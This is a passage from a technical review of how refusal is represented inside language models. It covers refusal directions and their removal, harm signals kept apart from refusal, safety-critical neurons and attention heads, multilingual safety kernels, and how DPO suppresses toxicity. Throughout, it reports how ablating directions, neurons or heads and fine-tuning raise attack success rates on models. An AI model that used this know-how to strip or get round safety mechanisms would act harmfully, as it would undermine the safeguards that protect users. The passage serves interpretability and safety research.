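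Several directions came close to meeting this standard, and removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction removed, and removing four together produced a higher rate than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that refusal has parallel parts. However, all the searches used the same target responses, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

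The search also made the drop in TruthfulQA scores 40% smaller on average. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.8 to 63.3, compared with 67.9 when the optimized direction was removed. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues observed therefore probably came from an imprecise choice of direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another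 than to those for unanswerable or unclear requests.

Adding any one of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers used a test set on which each unaltered model refused half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception and left the rates at 50% and 47%.

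Removal gave less uniform results. On a pool of prompts that the models should refuse, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal stopped 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively. Joad and colleagues infer that the kinds of refusal share a large common component.

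A calculation shows why a mixture could work so much better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and an individual part, all these parts are perpendicular, and any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Projecting out a direction that has cosine $\rho$ with the common part leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the common signal. For a single direction, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, so half the signal remains. Averaging 11 directions shrinks the individual parts relative to the common part, which raises $\rho^2$ to 0.92 and leaves only about 8% of the signal.

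Joad and colleagues write that removing a direction derived from safety refusals made such refusals collapse. This is hard to reconcile with their result on the pooled prompts, where removing the same direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals.

To see what the directions consist of, the researchers analyzed Gemma and a Llama model with sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few kinds, such as terse replies saying that the model does not understand. Language seems to matter less than the kind of request, since Wang et al. (2025) found in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction from one safety-aligned language transfers to others.

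The individual features mostly affect how the model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added the harmful-content direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations on ten prompts about the model itself, such as questions about its system prompt. The model normally deflects or declines these prompts by describing itself as a language model. With the direction added, it still refused more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the frequency was at most 2.16.

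A keyword judge can badly overstate the effect of an ablation, because the wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse can change separately. When Khindkar and Povarova removed a group of features linked to questions about the model itself, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 100% to 35% by phrase matching. The change was much smaller when a model judged the responses. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% of responses, deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of responses after the ablation were neither.

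For harmful requests, by contrast, removing features linked to harmful content cut refusals from 100% to 55% and raised compliance by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Each of these ablation tests used only 10 to 20 prompts.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In their data, harm and refusal went together because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. Separating the two requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

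Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at two positions in Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests that it refused, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. A few tokens later, after the fixed text that ends the user's turn, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless ones, so they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

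Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. They report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we cannot tell from refusals alone that the directions do different things.

They therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, such as making a cake, the unaltered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, the unaltered model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness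 direction changed the answer to "No".

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing, because a general push toward refusing would not produce "Certainly". The refusal direction is harder to interpret. On a harmless instruction, "No" is both the correct answer and a word associated with refusing, so an unchanged "No" is weak evidence about whether the model's assessment of harm changed. On a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which is the wrong answer. In a forum discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues explained that "refusal" in this task meant answering "No", and that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal-like words more likely. This shallow effect would be consistent with a suppressing component that acts directly on the opening tokens of a response.

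The separation also explains an apparent conflict in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text designed to defeat refusals strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, but they cite a previous study in which such strings barely changed a model's representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that on some prompts that got past refusal, the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

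Models also keep their ability to recognize harmful prompts when the refusal direction is removed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared three versions of a model in each of four families, at 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: a base model, an aligned model, and the aligned model with its refusal direction removed. AUROC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one along a fitted direction, averaged 0.982 across the 12 models, and removing the refusal direction changed it by at most 0.003. Base models did about as well, so most of the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones seems to develop before safety training.

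Llorente-Saguer summarized the same layer's activations in two ways, one using all the instruction's tokens and the other only the prompt's final token. The resulting directions were about 73° apart, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A low cosine similarity between "harmfulness" and "refusal" may therefore come partly from where and how the researcher measured them. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" is better evidence for two separate signals because it changes the model's answers.

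Other studies find a similar separation between harm and refusal across layers. *HARC* (2026) reports separable directions for the two in five model families, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that refused and answered prompts in a multilingual model differ most along the harm direction in a middle layer. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to that direction at every layer and grows much larger toward the end of the network.

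### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying with its first token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and the decision can form at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that were distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its outputs.

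For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five responses from each chain. In all four models, responses to a prompt varied less when they came from the same chain. Sharing a chain would make no difference if the decision came before the reasoning, so the chain itself affects the outcome. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the chain was sometimes enough to determine the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

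Directional ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms, far more than the small changes Arditi and colleagues measured. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability. The drop could also come from small errors that build up over a long chain of thought. Either way, a poor answer after ablation is weak evidence that the model lacked the capability, because the ablation may have damaged its reasoning.

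### From one direction to a thin layer

Directional ablation gives only indirect evidence that safety is a thin layer over an intact capability. Tests of general knowledge and mathematics show that the ablated model still works, but they do not measure how well it answers harmful requests. A high attack success rate means that a classifier counted many of the answers as harmful, but they may still be worse than the base model's would have been. If the answers are substantive, though, the capability probably was not completely erased for those requests.

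Nor can ablation tell us whether the promoting components were active before the researcher intervened, since removing the suppressing signal restores the answer under both cancellation and gating. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt leads to refusal under both accounts too. Reducing the signal by degrees might be more informative. Let $z = \hat r^\top h$ be the amount of the refusal direction present, and let the suppressing contribution be $-wz$ for some positive number $w$. For the answering score used earlier, which is above zero when the model tends to answer,

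$$s_{\text{cancel}} = P - wz, \qquad s_{\text{gate}} = G(z)\,P_0 - wz$$

With the numbers from the earlier worked example, $wz$ starts at 8 under cancellation and at 3 under gating. Halving $z$ gives a score of 5 − 4 = +1 under cancellation. With a gate that switches abruptly, the score is −1.5 if the gate is still closed and +3.5 if it has opened, so it should jump at some point instead of rising in a straight line. A researcher would have to look for the jump in the refusal gap, because refusal rates can change abruptly even when the underlying score changes smoothly. A gradual gate or the counterweights described earlier could still blur the difference between cancellation and gating.

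The word "thin" has better support. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B through training. The model formed directions that represent moral content during pretraining, and after safety training these still had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with their earlier form. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice what chance would give, so safety training created most of it. An exploratory forum report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, similarly found that directions from late in pretraining steer the aligned model modestly, while those from after pretraining steer it much more.

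Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its moral-judgment score changed by only 0.02. To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations within 42 pairs of matched requests. About three-quarters of the information that affected refusal lay outside the moral directions, and within them refusal depended mainly on a single signal for harm. Reblitz-Richardson calls the mechanism a gate, but the experiment tests the inputs to refusal and does not show whether the promoting components become inactive. The pattern differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

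Even in OLMo-3, a thin signal does not imply simple machinery. The residual stream is a sum, so the amount of the refusal direction in it after $L$ layers is also a sum:

$$\hat r^\top h_L = \hat r^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat r^\top\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

The total signal along the refusal direction could come from one attention head or from hundreds of components that each add a little. Directional ablation sets the total to zero in either case. Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues also selected directions for few side effects, which makes refusal more likely to seem thin. They showed that such a direction exists, but finding out how much of the network produces the signal requires measuring each component's contribution.

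## Neurons, attention heads and weights on which refusal depends

To find the parts of a network that produce the refusal signal, researchers usually remove parts and check whether the model still refuses. But a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so removing the weights that it uses to read English would end its refusals along with everything else it can do. Most studies deal with this by scoring every part twice, once on harmful requests that the model refuses and once on ordinary instructions. They then keep

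$$S = \text{Top}(I^{\text{safety}}) \setminus \text{Top}(I^{\text{ordinary}})$$

where $I$ is an importance score and "Top" selects the parts with the highest scores. The backslash takes away every part that also ranks high on ordinary instructions. Removing the parts that are left should stop refusals while leaving other abilities mostly intact.

### Sparse sets in Llama-2 and Llama-3

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed this method on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They rated individual weights, which they call neurons, with the unsigned gradient score described earlier. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the smaller model raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, both in ordinary chats and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning stayed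 above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact model.

Guessing would score about 0.375 on the six tests, because three offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. The drop from 0.58 to 0.50 therefore removes about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Wei and colleagues got a cleaner result by removing directions, which they call ranks, from the output of each weight matrix. They identified the directions that mattered most for refusals, excluded whatever ordinary responses also used, and removed the rest. In one case, removing no more than 2.5% of the directions raised the attack success rate to 71% in ordinary chats and above 90% under both attacks, with accuracy still at 0.58. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so these rates do not measure how competent the harmful answers were.

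The subtraction step was essential for preserving accuracy. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores without subtracting anything stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important safety direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. Both figures are close to guessing, so the parts that matter most for refusal are largely parts the model also needs for ordinary behavior. This overlap was smaller in feed-forward layers than in attention layers.

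*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) applied the same idea to whole neurons and attention channels. Li and Kim propose that when a model can already carry out harmful requests, safety training teaches it a binary choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, along with a few standard refusals. A choice that simple should need only a small part of the network.

They sorted the units of Llama-2-7B-chat into four groups. About 1.3% mattered only for safety, 13.3% only for ordinary tasks, 70.6% for both and 14.9% for neither. The table gives the results of removing the safety-only and task-only groups from this model and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

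| Model | Units removed | Attack success, with system prompt | Attack success, no system prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 3% | 18% | 58.3% |
| | Safety only (1.3%) | 19% | 84% | 56.9% |
| | Ordinary tasks only (13.3%) | 23% | 48% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 2% | 29% | 61.2% |
| | Safety only (1.4%) | 80% | 93% | 57.6% |
| | Ordinary tasks only (6.8%) | 16% | 24% | 44.4% |

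In Llama-3, removing the safety units reduced refusals far more than removing nearly five times as many units used for ordinary tasks, which is good evidence that the first group is specific to safety. The result for Llama-2 is less clear. With its system prompt included, removing the safety units raised the attack success rate to only 19%, slightly less than removing the units for ordinary tasks did. Directional ablation was also much less effective on Llama-2 when the system prompt was present, so refusal in this model seems to depend partly on something that neither intervention removes.

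Li and Kim also compared models' internal states on a harmful request with and without the opening words of a response. In aligned models, adding the start of a refusal changed the state less than adding the start of a compliant answer. In models without safety training, the opposite held. Li and Kim acknowledge that this pattern is necessary for their hypothesis but does not prove it, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

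### Attention heads

Attention heads could carry evidence of harm from the request to the start of the response. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2024) scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's output probabilities on a harmful request. Disabling the top-scoring head for each request, which altered 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had overlapping sets of important heads, so some of these heads probably acquire their role before safety training.

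Disabling a head had the largest effect when the researchers made it attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it added an uninformative average to the residual stream. Shrinking the head's output toward zero, which is closer to ordinary ablation, had less effect in both models. Some of the damage may therefore come from the misleading vector that the altered head adds rather than from the loss of its normal contribution.

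The score also has no sign, so heads that work against refusal, such as those in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, would score high too. Zhou and colleagues assume that any change to the model's refusals moves it toward compliance. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranks heads by how much each contributes along the refusal direction, and reports that masking a few of them is enough to bypass refusals.

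Three other models did not show the same dependence on a few heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 top-scoring heads reversed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of these models, which come from the Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma families. Backup heads could have taken over, or the score could have picked out the wrong heads. In either case, the Llama-2 result can't be assumed to hold for aligned models in general.

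The smallest sets of components found to control refusal are in feed-forward layers. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that a single neuron can be enough to control refusal in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Safety neurons in several languages

Aligned models often refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Two studies by overlapping teams examined whether refusals in different languages depend on the same parts of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

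Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers for neurons that refusal depends on, where a "neuron" is a single row or column of an attention weight matrix. For each language, they measured how much the model's output changed when they deactivated each neuron, using 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests. More than 90% of the top-scoring neurons were the same for both kinds of request. Removing these shared neurons left sets amounting to less than 0.3% of all neurons, and each set shared some neurons with the English set.

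In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward layers for neurons (single coordinates of a weight matrix's output) with higher values on harmful prompts than on safe ones. They ranked the neurons taking into account both the size of this difference and how much each neuron normally varies. They did this separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, and kept only the neurons that ranked high in all six. This intersection, the safety kernel, contained 0.12% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B.

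Both teams measured attack success rates on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. As a control, they also removed the same number of parts at random. The language mix differs between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Model | Parts removed | Unaltered | Random parts removed | Selected parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
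| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Each language's own set | 19.9% | 22.5% | 52.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Each language's own set | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Neurons shared with English | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons shared with English | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Safety kernel | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Safety kernel | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |

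Removing the shared neurons produced an increase of only 6 to 12 points, compared with 33 to 36 for removing each language's full set. These results do not support Zhang and colleagues' description of the two effects as comparable. The safety kernel is much better evidence for a mechanism common to several languages. It is about a quarter the size of the sets for individual languages, yet removing it produced 87% of their effect in Qwen and 90% in Llama.

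### What random controls show

The random controls rule out the explanation that damaging any small part of a model stops it from refusing. Xie and colleagues also matched the number of random coordinates in each weight matrix, so how the damage was distributed across matrices cannot explain the difference either.

Comparing against random parts matched in number and location is still a weak test of whether the original parts are specific to safety. Most parts of a large network matter little on any given prompt, so removing a random set usually does little damage. In *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), zeroing safety-critical neurons raised the rate of harmful responses by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2. But zeroing the safety-critical neurons also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random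 ones. A better control would remove parts that matter just as much for ordinary tasks. Li and Kim come close to this by comparing with units for ordinary tasks.

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compares removing a few sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B with steering the model along an ordinary direction in its activations. When steering was spread over every layer and the two changes had the same total size, removing features seemed more efficient at producing coherent harmful answers. Steering was more efficient when both changes were made at the same layer, so the features' apparent precision came from comparing them with an intervention at every layer.

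Random parts are also a useful control in training experiments. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on refusals while allowing changes only through the kernel's coordinates, which lowered the average attack success rate from 16.4% to 7.5% in Qwen and from 26.5% to 5.3% in Llama. An equally large set of coordinates selected in English alone did nearly as well, at 8.3% and 6.8%. They did not test a random set. *ACTR* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual reasoning models, found that training random neurons in Qwen3-8B can also improve safety, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4.4% to 52.0%, compared with 6.4% when selected neurons were trained. Developers can therefore teach refusal through parts with no special connection to it, but models refuse more precisely when the parts are chosen carefully.

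### Whether different searches find the same parts

If safety occupied a fixed region of the network, searches with different harmful prompts should find the same region. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published search methods, mostly on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of network parts found with all ten by the number found with at least one, so identical results would score 1.

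For single weights, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model and the score. For neurons it was 0.48 to 0.62. Subtracting the parts that mattered for ordinary instructions reduced the overlap to 0.15–0.37 for weights and 0.14–0.19 for neurons. A third method, which is applied to the small matrices that some fine-tuning methods add to a model, had an overlap of 0.01 to 0.45 before subtraction. For the fourth method, which selects whole layers, Li and colleagues confirmed that harmful and ordinary prompts begin to diverge in a consistent range of layers, but could not reproduce the step that identifies the exact safety layers.

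These numbers make the results look less stable than they may be, because a part has to appear in all ten sets to count as common. Suppose a share $c$ of every set is a fixed core and the rest is different each time. The overlap is then

$$\frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)}$$

If a core makes up 90% of every set, the overlap is only 0.47. Neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat have an overlap of 0.16 after subtraction, which could still come from a core that makes up about two-thirds of every set. Small sets chosen at random would have almost nothing in common, so the methods are finding some structure.

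Which parts are found depends on the prompts. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. Adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the dataset from a different source reduced it by 23.7%. Subtraction makes the sets more specific to safety, but it also removes many of the parts that the datasets agree on.

Li and colleagues compared datasets within each method. Comparing methods is harder because their sets consist of different things, such as weights, neurons and layers, but the two multilingual studies allow one comparison. Zhang and colleagues searched only attention layers and Xie and colleagues searched only feed-forward layers, so their sets cannot overlap. Removing either set from the same two models greatly weakened refusal. Refusal therefore depends on more than either set alone, and the small percentages partly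 reflect where each team looked.

### The dispute over safety subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in the changes that training makes to the weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the $k$ directions in which the difference was largest. If $U_k$ is the matrix of these directions, any later update $\Delta$ splits into a part inside their subspace and a part perpendicular to it:

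$$\Delta = P_k\Delta + (I-P_k)\Delta, \qquad P_k = U_kU_k^\top$$

The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on harmful data and on mathematics, and measured the share of each weight update that fell inside the subspace, $\|P_k\Delta\|^2/\|\Delta\|^2$. The share was about the same for both, and no larger than for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. This is evidence against the subspace being specific to safety, because harmful fine-tuning should then change the weights mainly inside it, and fine-tuning on mathematics should mostly leave it alone.

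They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. This part changed behavior more than a random projection of the same size did. But it increased mathematical ability after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful data, so the subspace seems to contain directions in which any training is especially effective.

For the opposite test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 0.74 to 0.81 and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the part of the update inside the subspace shrank both gains, when it should have reduced harmfulness without reducing mathematical ability. It reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random directions did, and harmfulness at a similar rate.

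These tests depend on one choice of subspace. To look for others, the researchers compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the main directions of two updates, as perpendicular vectors of length 1, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. The squared norm adds up the squared inner products between all pairs, so the overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning and the original alignment training change safety in opposite directions, so a shared safety subspace should make their overlap especially large. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between harmful and mathematical fine-tuning. The results were similar for models that the researchers had trained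 on safety data alone.

A model can have a sparse set of safety weights without having a safety subspace, because a small set of weights need not occupy a small subspace. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns that is nonzero only along its diagonal acts on all 4,096 directions, although just 0.024% of its entries are nonzero. Similarly, 3% of a matrix's weights, if scattered across it, can affect nearly every direction of its output. A search for a few directions would not single out these weights, and neither would a measure of overlap between subspaces.

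The 2.5% of directions that Wei and colleagues removed are harder to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable, because these directions do form linear subspaces. However, the two teams constructed their subspaces differently. Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions of largest change, while Wei and colleagues looked at the model's outputs on safety data and subtracted what ordinary responses also used. Before that subtraction, Wei and colleagues also found that the top safety direction was indispensable for ordinary tasks, so the two studies agree that the dominant directions are shared. Ponkshe and colleagues' tests do not rule out a smaller subspace that remains after subtraction, so their general conclusion goes further than their evidence.

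The result of their test on activations is also compatible with a refusal direction. They compared the subspaces that activations occupy on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other. But this measure depends on which directions the activations occupy, not on where prompts lie along them. If harmful prompts all lie at +1 along some direction and harmless ones at −1, their subspaces overlap perfectly even though a simple threshold separates the prompts.

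### Necessary parts and stored safety

A removal test can show that refusal depends on a component, but not that safety training stored anything there. Suppose one component recognizes that a request is harmful, a second carries this information to the end of the prompt, and a third turns it into the words of a refusal. Removing any of the three would end refusals, even if safety training had changed only the third. The test can also miss a component that training did change, if backup components compensate for its removal. Li and Kim write that safety relies on the critical units they identify but is not constructed by those units.

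The components that refusal depends on may also control only some of a model's safety behavior. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that 50 neurons control a model's refusal template, but that the model still warns about harm after 500 neurons are ablated.

If a model's safety depended only on the selected weights, freezing them during later fine-tuning should preserve it. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 ordinary examples, attacks on it succeeded 94% of the time. Freezing the 67% of weights most important for safety reduced this only to 89%. With ten examples, freezing reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

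Li and Kim report more success. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary instructions raised the share of highly harmful responses to harmful requests from 0.3% to 16.1%. Freezing the units for safety and those that served both purposes limited this to 4.5%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Li and Kim froze whole units and used GPT-4 as a judge instead of searching for refusal phrases. They also froze more than 70% of the units, although only 1.3% mattered solely for safety. Neither result suggests that protecting a very small set of weights can preserve a model's safety.

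Testing whether the parts are sufficient for refusal would give better evidence of where it is stored. Xie and colleagues recorded the average state of the kernel's coordinates while models were refusing in English and Chinese, then added it to the same coordinates when the models received harmful requests in other languages. The attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. The kernel is therefore necessary for refusal and can also promote it. But in Llama the added state prevented only about 15% of the harmful answers, so refusal in these languages must also depend on things outside the kernel.

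The set of necessary parts can also change with training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to refuse while its current safety neurons are set to zero, so that other neurons have to learn the task. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Wei and colleagues' procedure to four models before and after a different kind of safety training. After that training, removing safety neurons weakened refusal much less and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks more. The sparse sets in current models therefore seem to result from how developers trained those models, and refusal does not have to depend on so few parts.

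For most of these sets, it is also unclear whether refusal involves cancellation. Wei and colleagues' score is unsigned, so it can select both weights that promote answering and weights that suppress it. Removing the whole set made the models answer, which suggests that the suppressing weights had the larger combined effect but does not show whether the promoting weights were active during a refusal.

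## Components that push in opposite directions

To find cancellation, researchers have to measure which way each component pushes. The most detailed measurements of this kind concern toxic language, a simpler problem than refusal because the model only has to continue a sentence without insults or obscenities.

### Toxic neurons under DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the residual stream, then searched for feed-forward neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors raise the scores of insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the final residual stream lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

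Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic neurons' output vectors hardly changed, but their activations fell. The researchers concluded that small weight changes throughout the network shift the residual stream just enough to avoid activating these neurons. On this account, DPO is a case of dampening, because it bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They also studied Llama-2-7B in the published version.

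Yang and colleagues tested whether dampening a few toxic neurons is enough to explain the effect. For each neuron $i$, they measured how much its contribution along the direction $w$ of a toxicity probe changed:

$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\big)\cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector and $m_i$ is its activation averaged over the text the model generated from 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic continuations. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO than before.

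This projection measures only a neuron's direct contribution, so Yang and colleagues also used activation patching. In the original model, they fixed the activations of chosen neurons at their average values in the DPO-trained model, then measured the toxicity of the generated text. If those neurons accounted for all of DPO's effect, the patched model's text would be no more toxic than the trained model's.

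| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-lowering neurons patched | All toxicity-raising neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. These percentages depend on the method. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributes 31.8% of the reduction to the toxic neurons, the highest of these estimates, which still leaves about two-thirds unexplained. Another workshop version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, uses projections onto the probe and puts their share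 at 4.9%.

The rest comes from small changes in neurons across the network. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether the output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, so two of the groups added toxicity before training and the other two reduced it.

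| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Contribution before DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Promotes toxicity | Promotes it less |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Promotes toxicity | Promotes it less |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Suppresses toxicity | Suppresses it more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Suppresses toxicity | Suppresses it more |

DPO dampens the two groups that promote toxicity and strengthens the two that suppress it. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the neurons in the top row. Yang and colleagues patched the groups cumulatively, starting with the two that promote toxicity. These accounted for 81% of the total patching effect in GPT-2 Medium, 66% in Gemma and 54% in Mistral, but only 14% in Llama. A different order might give different shares, but DPO seems to work mainly by dampening in GPT-2 Medium and by strengthening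 suppression in Llama.

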